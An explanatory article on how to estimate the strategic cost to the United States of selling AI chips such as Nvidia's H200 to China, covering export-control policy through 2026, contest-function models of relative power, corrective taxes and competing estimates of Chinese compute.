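# The balance-of-power cost of selling AI chips to a rival, and why estimates of it differ by orders of magnitude

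## What a chip sale to a rival puts at stake

The balance-of-power cost of an AI chip sale is the relative power that the seller's country loses when a rival country obtains the chips. Chipmakers report their revenue from such sales every quarter, but relative power has no market price, so anyone comparing the two has to estimate the loss. Few public studies express that estimate in dollars. The amounts that people publish, or that their positions imply, can differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

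The main case is the sale of American chips to China. The US government restricted these sales in October 2022 and partly reopened them in 2025 and 2026. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips and pays TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, to make them.

### AI chips and export controls

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Nvidia first built such processors, known as GPUs, to draw the images in computer games. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used them for AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and Nvidia then turned its investment towards AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Only a few companies can manufacture these chips, which also depend on a special kind of fast memory that is in short supply.

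Developers need chips both to train AI models and to run them. To train a model, they pass huge quantities of text and other data through a network and adjust its billions of internal numbers after each batch. A single chip would need many centuries to train a leading model, so developers link tens of thousands of chips and finish within months. Running the finished model uses chips for every answer, so a company with more of them can serve more users or let its models work longer on hard problems. "Compute" means computing power for both purposes. Analysts count it in chips weighted by their performance, often in "H200-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that 900,000 H200s would come close to all the compute that OpenAI had deployed worldwide at the end of 2025. Chinese AI companies say a shortage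 of chips is the main constraint on their progress.

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on licences for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the two relevant licensing standards. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence by default, which some lawyers regard as an effective ban. Under case-by-case review, an exporter that meets the conditions has a real chance of approval. The underlying 2018 statute is aimed at exports that could make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country.

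American companies sold a wide range of chips and tools to China before 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that those sales brought in revenue and helped China develop some competitive capabilities of its own.

### US policy towards China, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the limits. Nvidia then made the H20, a Hopper-generation chip with its performance reduced to stay within the new limits. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in August, in return for 15% of the revenue. The Chinese government then discouraged the country's companies from buying the chip.

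Attention then turned to two stronger chips, the H200 and the B30A. The H200 is a full-strength Hopper chip from 2024 with roughly six times the processing power of the H20. The B30A is a reduced version of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market with about half the power of its top Blackwell chip. President Trump considered allowing Blackwell sales but settled on the H200, and in December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25% share. The arrangement did not cover the B30A, which had already become a standard example in arguments about how such sales would affect the balance of power.

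The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into force on 15 January 2026, moving the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. An exporter must also certify that the sale will delay no American order, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collects its 25% as an import tariff when the chips enter the country for testing on their way from Taiwan to China.

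The think tank CNAS calculated that the cap allowed exports of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026. The cap was half the total sold to American buyers, which had stopped growing at about 1.8 million because most of them had moved on to newer chips. CNAS also warned that the administration could change the rule or approve exports above the cap whenever it chose.

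Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to the Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

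The week before the halt, Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, which the controls on physical shipments did not cover. The week of the halt, the government moved to close that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

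The new rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. That works out to about 760 H200 chips at their rated speed. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

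A licensed chip sale adds less to China's position if the buyer could have found the chips elsewhere, so the scale of smuggling matters for any valuation of the sale. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they draw, have been smuggled.

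### Three kinds of loss

A critic who says a chip sale hurts America may mean an absolute loss, in which the country ends up with less than it would have had without the sale. The most likely cause is scarce manufacturing capacity. The H200 is made on the same production lines as the better Blackwell chips, and even before the January rule, TSMC's chief executive had said demand for advanced manufacturing was about three times capacity. If making a batch for Shenzhen delays an order for Texas, an American company has less compute that year.

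A sale gives Chinese laboratories compute they would otherwise lack, but the harm to the United States depends on what they do with it. A Chinese hospital that uses the chips to read scans faster does Americans no harm, while a military unit that uses them to plan cyberattacks may do a good deal.

A sale can also change the balance between the two countries, even if it doesn't delay any American buyer's chips. The usual measure is the compute ratio, one country's AI compute divided by its rival's. The table uses invented numbers and counts each country's installed stock. American buyers add 200 units during the year, China adds 5 from its own factories and other sources, and the sale would bring China 5 more.

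| | United States | China | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| End of the year, no sale | 300 | 15 | 20 |
| End of the year, with the sale | 300 | 20 | 15 |
| End of the year, sale filled from American orders | 295 | 20 | 14.75 |

The American advantage grows from 10 to 15 over the year of the sale, but would have grown to 20 without it. A seller can correctly claim that the United States pulled further ahead. Opponents are also right that the sale left the advantage a quarter smaller than it would have been. Only their comparison isolates the effect of the decision, because it uses a counterfactual, meaning what the rival would have had without the sale. CNAS made the same distinction about the real policy. If American compute keeps tripling every year while exports to China stay fixed, it said, the lead will widen, and this would "mitigate but not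 eliminate" the harm. The absolute loss may add little. In the last row, taking the chips away from American customers lowers the ratio only from 15 to 14.75, because 5 units are a small share of the American stock, though a large share of the Chinese one.

Ordinary accounts record only the absolute loss. An American company that waits for chips loses business or pays more for a substitute, and its books show the loss in dollars. China's gain belongs in the books of Alibaba or Tencent. No company or statistical office keeps an account of the balance of power between the two countries, which belongs to neither the buyer nor the seller. An externality is an effect of a trade that its price leaves out. The security externality of a chip sale is its effect on a country's safety, and Nvidia has no commercial reason to add it to the price, nor Alibaba to pay it.

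The government's January rule has the same gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the change would bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of form-filling. It described the rule's primary direct benefit as an improvement in national security but put no number on that benefit. The law did not require one, because export rules are exempt from the usual analysis of regulatory costs.

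The conditions in the rule address all three losses but don't estimate the size of any. The guarantees about American orders and factory capacity guard against an absolute loss, and the screening of customers is meant to control how China uses its gain. The cap addresses the balance of power, as does the stated aim that the computing capabilities of the destination country should "not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That test is lenient, since in the invented example China could import another 280 units after the sale, fourteen times its stock of 20, before it matched the United States.

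### Two sides without a common unit

Sellers generally quote revenue, while opponents quote compute ratios or months of lead, meaning how many months one country's best AI models come out before comparable models from the rival. Kress gave investors a dollar figure for a quarter's sales, and CNAS gave policymakers a number of H200-equivalents. Because these figures are in different units, one can't be subtracted from the other.

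At the December hearing, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang that "Profit will never come before patriotism". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising his company's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Taken literally, Scott's statement means that no amount of profit could justify any loss of security. US policy has never followed that rule, since American companies may still sell China older chip technology, and some advanced chips under licence. A government that permits some of this trade and forbids the rest is already trading security against profit, whether or not anyone states how much of one it will accept for the other.

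Huang's standard, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. This resembles the aim in the January rule, and under it the size of the advantage doesn't matter as long as there is one. Craig Singleton, a critic of the sales, says in *Secure Line Readout* (2026), a briefing from the advocacy group FDD Action, that "compute is power" and that advanced chips are strategic assets rather than mere commercial goods. If compute is power, every chip sold weakens America's position, including the first. People who hold these two views can agree on every chip count and still disagree about whether a fall in the ratio from 20 to 15 does any harm.

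### From chips to dollars

To set the loss beside the revenue, an analyst has to convert chips into dollars, and the conversion takes four steps.

1. From chips to compute: how much computing power the rival gains beyond the counterfactual, after allowing for its own factories, smuggling and rented capacity.
2. From compute to months: how far the extra computing power shortens the seller's lead in AI.
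3. From months to power: how much a shorter lead changes each country's chance of prevailing in a military or political contest.
4. From power to dollars: what that change is worth, given the stake, which is the dollar value of prevailing rather than losing.

The estimate is roughly a product, so disagreements multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a cautious analyst and an alarmed one differ by a factor of five at each of four steps. Their final estimates differ by a factor of 625, even if neither holds an extreme view on any single step. If one puts the cost of a sale at $1 billion, the other puts it at $625 billion.

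If any step in the chain is zero, so is the whole product. Someone who is sure that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would have filled every order Nvidia lost can put the cost at zero without deciding what American primacy is worth. Someone who thinks a few months' lead in AI confers no lasting power also gets zero, two steps later in the chain, even if they accept the highest estimate of the compute sold.

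## A formula for the value of relative power

### How trade strengthens a rival

The political scientist Joanne Gowa set out the security externality of trade in 1989. A country imports what others make more cheaply, which frees labour and money, and its government can turn some of that surplus into military power. If a country imports goods for $6 billion that would cost $10 billion to make at home, it has $4 billion left for warships, even if the goods are civilian ones such as washing machines. Those warships make the exporter less safe if the importer is a rival, but safer if the importer is an ally.

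A buyer of AI chips gets a product with direct military uses, as well as savings that depend on the price. If Nvidia charged a Chinese customer nearly as much as Huawei would for equivalent compute, the sale would free little money for other spending, and nearly all the harm would come from compute that Huawei could not have supplied.

If governments act on this externality, allies should trade more with each other than rivals do. In 1993, Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested this prediction on eighty years of trade between major powers, starting in 1905. Allies did trade more, and the effect was stronger when two blocs dominated world politics than when several great powers competed. Other researchers got different results, and Long's *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (2003) described the earlier findings as inconsistent.

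The pattern is clearer for dual-use goods, where the externality should be largest. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, found that in 1990 countries in the same Cold War bloc traded these goods as if the trade were subsidized by 40%. By 2019 the effect had vanished. Fan, Handley and Limão (2026) found that between 1965 and 2010, countries that had agreed to control the same sensitive exports traded more with each other. The extra trade was about as large as that between countries with a preferential trade deal. Countries that trust each other probably trade more anyway, so these comparisons can't prove that fear of a rival's gains caused the pattern.

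### When relative gains matter

Joseph Grieco, another political scientist, argued in 1988 that governments often turn down beneficial deals because the other side would benefit more. A country's absolute gain is how much better off a deal makes it, and its relative gain is how much more it gets than the other side. On Grieco's view, an American government could reasonably refuse a sale that enriched both countries if the rival gained more.

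Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern about relative gains can block cooperation between two countries but has much less effect among several. A country that refuses a profitable deal with one competitor falls behind the others that keep trading.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) traced the concern with relative gains to governments' circumstances rather than their goals. Even a government that cares only about prosperity has to watch its neighbour's gains if the neighbour could use them to attack. According to E-International Relations' summary of the debate, cooperation is therefore hard unless fighting would do heavy damage. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions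 let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons to care about relative gains.

It also matters how quickly a rival can turn the goods it buys into military strength. Governments have let their companies trade with an enemy even during a war, when they expected the war to end first. The MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* gives the example of Britain, which expected a short war in 1914 and at first allowed exports of cotton, jute and steel to Germany.

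Two countries dominate AI, so Snidal's condition fits chips better than it fits most goods. Powell's condition is harder to judge. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them would be extremely destructive, but a large lead in AI might let one coerce the other without fighting.

### The contest function

A contest function is a formula that turns two sides' resources into each side's chance of prevailing. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known version in 1980 to study lobbying. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied it to conflicts in general, from battles to lawsuits. For two sides it is:

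p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

- A is the resources of the seller's country, for example its installed stock of AI compute.
- B is the rival's resources, measured in the same way.
- m is the decisiveness, which sets how strongly an advantage in resources affects the outcome.
- p is the chance that the seller's country prevails, and the rival's chance is 1 − p.

Hirshleifer noted that p can also stand for a share of the prize if the two sides divide it. The formula assumes that both sides use their resources equally well, but an analyst can multiply A or B by an effectiveness factor if they don't.

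If m were zero, resources would have no effect and each side would have an even chance of winning. At m = 1, each side's chance equals its share of the total resources, so a country with twice its rival's compute wins two times in three. At m = 3, that country wins eight times in nine. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches the classic Lanchester equations of combat, in which the stronger side always wins.

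Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya found that economists have derived this ratio formula in four ways, some from luck in the contest and others from axioms. None of them gives a value of m for AI.

The loss from a sale follows from the odds of prevailing, p/(1 − p), which equal (A/B)^m. A 1% rise in B therefore lowers the odds by about m per cent. A 1% fall in the odds lowers p by about p(1 − p) per cent, measured in percentage points. Multiplying the two effects gives the fall in p, and multiplying again by the stake turns it into money:

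loss ≈ stake × m × p(1 − p) × (rise in B ÷ B)

In the earlier invented example, a sale raised China's stock from 15 units to 20 while the United States had 300. With m = 1, p is 0.952 before the sale and B rises by a third, so the formula gives a fall in p of 0.0151, compared with an exact fall of 0.0149. If the stake were $1 trillion, the loss would be about $15 billion.

The answer also depends on which compute ratio goes into the formula. In the same example, the ratio of the year's additions falls from 40 to 20, and the ratio of installed stocks falls from 20 to 15. With m = 1, p falls by 0.023 if the formula uses additions, about 50% more than if it uses installed stocks.

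### Why decisiveness can make a sale cheap or ruinous

The approximation works for small changes. For a sale that doubles the rival's compute, calculating p before and after the sale is better. The table shows the results for two starting ratios, again with illustrative numbers.

| Decisiveness (m) | From 10:1 to 5:1 | Fall in p | From 2:1 to 1:1 | Fall in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.613 to 0.580 | 0.033 | 0.535 to 0.500 | 0.035 |
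| 1 | 0.909 to 0.833 | 0.076 | 0.667 to 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.999 to 0.992 | 0.007 | 0.889 to 0.500 | 0.389 |

The damage from doubling the rival's power hardly depends on the starting ratio when m = 0.2, but when m = 3 it is 56 times as large at 2:1 as at 10:1.

Decisiveness enters the loss formula twice, as the factor m and through the factor p(1 − p). A higher m makes every change in resources count for more. The factor p(1 − p) measures how open the contest is, peaking at 0.25 when the two sides are level and shrinking towards zero as one of them becomes certain to win. At 10:1, a decisiveness of 3 makes the seller's country almost certain to prevail, even if the rival doubles its compute. At 2:1, the outcome is still open, and doubling the rival's compute removes the whole advantage.

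For any given lead, the estimated harm first rises with decisiveness, m, and then falls. A small sale does the most damage when m is about 0.7 if the ratio is 10:1, and about 2.2 if it is 2:1. If the lead is large enough, the belief that compute will decide everything therefore counts in favour of selling, at least for the first sale.

Repeated sales can each lower p by more than the last. Starting from 10:1 with m = 3, three successive doublings of the rival's compute lower p by 0.007, 0.052 and 0.278. By Hirshleifer's formula for the turning point, the weaker side gains more from each added unit than from the last until it has 79% of the stronger side's resources. An official who judges each sale separately would see that the first barely lowers p, but miss that it makes the next one lower p by more.

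### A tax equal to the harm

A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, raises a good's price by the harm that the last unit sold does to third parties. For chips, the contest formula gives that harm as stake × m × p(1 − p) ÷ B for each unit of compute. A buyer who values the chips at more than the price plus the tax can still buy them. Washington's 25% share works like an export tax, but without an estimate of the harm, nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low.

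Alekseev and Lin, economists at Harvard Business School, work out the best tax for dual-use goods. In their basic model, two countries trade, and each has households, companies and a defence department that buys goods with tax money. Each government wants its households to consume more and wants a high ratio of its own military goods to its rival's. It spends on defence until the last dollar is worth as much there as it would be if households spent it.

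That condition gives the harm a dollar value. Suppose the rival's military goods become 1% cheaper, so its army can buy 1% more. Because only the ratio of the two sides' forces matters, this does the same damage as losing 1% of the home country's forces. The home government's budget choices imply that replacing those forces is worth about 1% of its military spending. This method is a form of revealed preference, which infers what something is worth to people from what they give up for it.

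The security part of the export tax depends on three main things.

- How much of the good ends up with the rival's military, including through other products. The model weights this share by the ratio of the home country's military spending to the rival's.
- How much of it comes back to the home country inside imports, since the tax makes those dearer.
- How easily the rival can replace it. If substitutes are plentiful, the tax drives buyers away without weakening the rival's army much.

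Alekseev and Lin illustrate this with American chips. They suppose that of each dollar of exports to China, about 20 cents goes to the Chinese military and 10 cents returns to the United States in electronics. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that the United States spends three times as much on defence as China and that a 1% price rise cuts Chinese purchases by 5%. Multiplying the 20 cents by three gives a weighted military share of 60 cents. Subtracting the returning 10 cents leaves 50, and dividing by 5 gives a tax of 10 cents in every dollar the buyer pays. If Chinese purchases fell by only 2.5%, the tax would double. Any tax meant to exploit the seller's market power would be added to this one. If a government can choose only between free trade and a ban, a ban is better when the ideal tax is high enough.

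To see whether real controls follow this logic, Alekseev and Lin used American defence contracts to score thousands of goods. Each score combines the share of a good that reaches the military with how hard the good is to replace. The chance that a good was on the European Union's dual-use list in 2018 rose from 5% at the bottom of the ranking to 50% at the top. The score matched the list far better than direct sales to the military did. Governments also seem to weigh commercial importance and technology. *Geopolitical Distance and Targeted Trade*, a Federal Reserve System working paper, finds that export controls fall disproportionately on high-technology products and valuable trade relationships.

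Alekseev and Lin then applied a fuller model to a possible conflict between the United States and China. The model contains a contest function like Hirshleifer's, and they estimated its exponent from how Western military spending responded to the Eastern bloc's. Western spending fell less than Eastern spending after the Cold War, which suggested an exponent of about 0.5. Their five estimates ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. They also inferred a stake from military budgets of 2.5 times America's annual GDP, or 0.36 times excluding existing weapons stockpiles.

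An exponent of 0.5 would make the starting ratio fairly unimportant. Doubling the rival's resources would lower p by 0.069 from a starting ratio of 10:1 and by 0.086 from 2:1. But the estimate describes military goods in general, over a period when neither bloc had modern AI, and nobody has shown that compute has the same decisiveness as tanks and aircraft. The estimate also assumes that Western governments chose their budgets as the best response to the other side's.

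In the US–China simulation, export taxes have modest effects. American taxes on exports to China, imposed without allies, raise the ratio of American to Chinese military goods by 1.7%, while Chinese taxes on exports to America shift it 2.1% the other way. If allies join in, the American policy has three times the effect of the Chinese one. Smuggling more than halves the effects. If the Chinese government can protect its army by taxing households more, the shift in the military ratio shrinks to 0.3%. Subsidising America's own defence industry raises the ratio by 11%.

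These results may understate how much AI chips affect military power. The model counts a good as dangerous to the extent that a foreign military buys it or products made with it. Semiconductors scored lower than radio electronics partly because armies can use civilian versions and stockpile them. A chip in one of Alibaba's data centres would barely count, even if Alibaba used it to train a model that later changed the military balance. Alekseev and Lin acknowledge that Nvidia's AI chips may be a bottleneck for innovation, but they leave the spread of technology to future research.

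### Power through dependence

Some newer models of geoeconomics, the study of how countries use trade and finance to gain power, treat the source of power differently. In 2023 and 2024 papers, the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger study how a dominant country can win concessions by threatening to cut others off from goods or finance they depend on. Alekseev and Lin contrast such models, which specify how countries bargain, with their own, which derives only the best tax for a given risk of conflict.

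The contest function leaves out the power to coerce, because it treats a chip in China only as a resource for China. In a model of coercion, the sale may also give the United States something to withhold later, which gives China a reason to limit its purchases. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports would fit that account, although a desire to protect Chinese chipmakers would also explain them.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

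With more than two contestants, each one's chance of winning is its own resources raised to the power m, divided by the sum of the same quantity for everyone. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute, China has 1 and a third power has 5, with m = 1. Doubling China's compute lowers the American chance by 0.037, about half the loss in the two-player case, because part of China's gain comes from the third power. If the third power is a close ally whose victory would suit Washington just as well, its loss counts too, which brings the total to 0.055. The estimate therefore depends on which countries' success the seller regards as its own.

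The formula holds the stake constant, but Hirshleifer pointed out that a fuller model would let the value of the prize depend on what the players do. At m = 1, a fall from 10:1 to 5:1 lowers p from 0.909 to 0.833. If the sale also helped produce discoveries that made the winner's position 9% more valuable, the seller's expected payoff would be unchanged. A larger stake offsets the lower p only if winning becomes better. If the stake grows because losing becomes worse, the seller's country is both more likely to lose and worse off if it does.

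Both countries' resources, A and B, can change after a sale. The United States might build more data centres to restore its lead, in which case the cost of the sale is that extra spending rather than a lower chance of prevailing. China might put the money it saved on chips into something else that adds to its power. *Trade and Insecure Resources* (Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2013) uses a model to show that free trade between countries with a territorial or resource dispute can lead them to arm so heavily that the cost exceeds the usual gains from trade. Depending on world prices, one or all of the rivals in the model can end up worse off than with no trade.

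**Differences instead of ratios.** In the ratio formula, only A/B affects the outcome. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the gap between the two sides decides it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and k has the same role as m, with a value that depends on the units. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts in which the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired. The difference form also allows for peace. Under the ratio form, if neither side spent anything, either could win everything with a tiny effort, so at least one side would always make that effort.

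In the earlier example, a sale raises China's stock from 15 to 20 against America's 300. Under the difference formula with k = 0.02, one of the values Hirshleifer plotted, p falls by 0.0003, compared with 0.0149 under the ratio formula with m = 1. The choice between these two standard formulas therefore changes the estimated cost by a factor of more than forty, even if everyone agrees about the chips and the stake. A smaller k would narrow the difference. A seller who points to the growing gap in compute is implicitly using the difference formula, while an opponent who quotes the compute ratio is using the ratio formula.

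**Shared danger.** The basic formula assumes that whatever one side loses, the other gains. A war or a serious accident with AI could harm both. Let q be the chance of such a disaster, and D the amount by which it is worse for the seller's country than simply losing the contest. The expected payoff, measured from the outcome of losing, is then:

(1 − q) × p × stake − q × D

A sale can now help or hurt by changing q as well as p. Suppose D equals the stake, the chance of disaster, q, is 5%, and a sale takes the ratio from 10:1 to 5:1 with m = 1. The seller's country would break even if the sale cut q to about 1%. If the sale raised q to 6%, the total loss would be about a quarter larger than the loss from the fall in p alone.

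It's hard to know which way q would move. Trade gives both countries something to lose in a war, but Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and fought anyway. A closer race might also push AI companies in both countries to cut back on safety testing. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) combines a standard trade model with a model of negotiations between hostile countries, so that a change in trade policy also changes the risk of war. Applying this to chips would require estimating how each sale affects Beijing's and Washington's willingness to settle a dispute, and that effect is at least as hard to measure as decisiveness.

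## How much computing power a sale adds

In the contest formula, the damage from a chip sale depends on the percentage by which the sale raises the rival's compute. To find that percentage, an analyst has to estimate how much compute the rival would have with and without the sale.

1. Multiply the number of chips sold by the performance of each chip.
2. Subtract the compute that the buyers would otherwise have found elsewhere. The remainder is the rival's gain.
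3. Divide the gain by all the compute the rival would have had without the sale.

If the chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers, the sale reduces American computing power as well as increasing the rival's.

If China has many other sources of compute, a sale matters less, both because Chinese companies can more easily replace the chips in the order and because those chips add proportionally less to what China already has.

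Nvidia had $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October 2026 but did not say how many chips it sold. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the reported price for Chinese buyers as about $27,000 per H200. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 chips, or fewer if the revenue included servers and other equipment.

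### Performance per chip

Analysts often count compute in "H100-equivalents", named after the H100, an earlier Hopper chip. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so the order comes to 89,000 H100-equivalents.

Chips from different generations are harder to compare. Blackwell chips can calculate with numbers only 4 bits long (FP4), while Hopper chips need at least 8 bits (FP8). Shorter numbers make calculations faster but less accurate. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) lists rated speeds that make a B300, the top Blackwell chip, worth 2.5 H200s if both use FP8 and 7.6 if the B300 uses FP4. The US government's measure, which multiplies speed by the number of bits, gives 3.8. In late 2025, industry experts told IFP that no company was yet using FP4 to speed up training.

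Nvidia claims a much larger gap in its marketing, which says Blackwell runs models 30 times as fast as the H200. IFP divided that figure by 2 because few companies used FP4 fully, by 3.5 because the test had favoured Blackwell's networking, and by 2.5 because an H200 costs less. That left Blackwell with 1.7 times the H200's performance per dollar.

Processing speed is also a poor guide to how useful some chips are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that the H20 is much slower than an H100 but arguably better at answering users' requests, because that work depends heavily on memory. Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their rated speeds suggest. According to McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's rated speed, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek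 found that it performed only 60% as well as the H100.

### The Institute for Progress scenarios

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) forecast how much new compute each country would get in 2026 if Washington allowed B30A sales. It assumed American designers would supply the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. Three-quarters of the American chips not sold to China would go to buyers in the United States. Under a perfectly enforced ban, US buyers would receive 5.17 million, or 31 times China's total.

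The other scenarios differ in how many chips China obtains and whether manufacturers can expand output to fill the extra orders. Each figure is the ratio of the computing power the United States adds in one year to the computing power China adds in the same year.

| Scenario for 2026 | Output expands | Output is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, with 4% of planned American output smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
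| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| China buys heavily from every American designer | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 |

The 26% matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% is close to the share of revenue that some foreign suppliers of chipmaking equipment got from China in 2024, which was over 40% because Chinese companies were stockpiling the equipment.

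IFP's summary compares the first row with the third, where the ratio falls from 31 to 4. But IFP also assumed that legal sales would end smuggling. If smuggling would have continued under a ban, the right comparison is between 11.7 and 4.0, and the same purchases cut the ratio by a factor of about three instead of nearly eight.

The H200 study found an American advantage of 21 to 49 times in compute made in 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling. According to its summary, unrestricted H200 sales would reduce this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The often-quoted 1.2 is the most extreme case, and the body of the study gives it as 1.3. The figures with and without sales should be compared in the same number format. In FP8, the advantage falls from 21 times to between 1.3 and 4.0. In FP4, which only Blackwell chips can use, it falls from 49 times to between 2.1 and 6.7.

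The H200 scenarios keep China's spending the same as in the B30A study, but each dollar buys less compute. IFP estimated that, at FP8 precision, a training cluster of H200s delivers 70% of the performance per dollar of a B300 cluster. A Chinese laboratory could still match an American cluster by paying about 50% more.

Actual policy never allowed unlimited sales. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the key question is whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. IFP estimated that the cap in the January rule would allow 800,000 to 1 million chips, and that a million would give China about four times the compute it could make itself in 2026. CNAS put the cap at about twice Chinese production. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, about as much as the cap allows. Analysts who agree on the size of the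 cap can therefore differ by a factor of four on how much it would add relative to China's own production.

### New compute and installed compute

The American lead looks smaller in estimates of installed compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, a ratio of about 7:1. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 5:1 and one from the research organisation RAND of up to 10:1.

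Some of this spread comes from incomplete data. Epoch AI's records of large computing clusters cover only 10–20% of world capacity, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) advised readers to treat the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds, so the real ratio may be lower than the recorded one.

The 31:1 ratio describes one year's additions under a ban that nobody evades. China's installed compute also includes chips it bought legally, smuggled or made itself in earlier years, so the ratio of installed compute can be much lower. Epoch AI's figures for each country's share imply that at the end of 2025 the United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million worldwide, and China about 2 million. If the United States adds 19.6 million in 2026, as IFP forecast, and China adds only Huawei's 880,000, the ratio of additions is 22:1,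 while the ratio of installed compute rises from about 7:1 to 12:1. The installed ratio changes quickly because the stock is growing so fast. It tripled worldwide in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The ratio also depends on how an analyst assigns each chip to a country. Epoch AI estimated that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but these companies rent much of it to others. If Oracle owns a chip in Malaysia and ByteDance rents it, the chip is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Use probably matters most for the balance of power, although the owner can end the renter's access.

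### Where China gets its compute

In 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated all the compute available to China, including capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The figures are in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
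| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analysis used the workload of Chinese models to estimate the figure and also got about 2.8 million, but acknowledged relying on a lot of guesswork.

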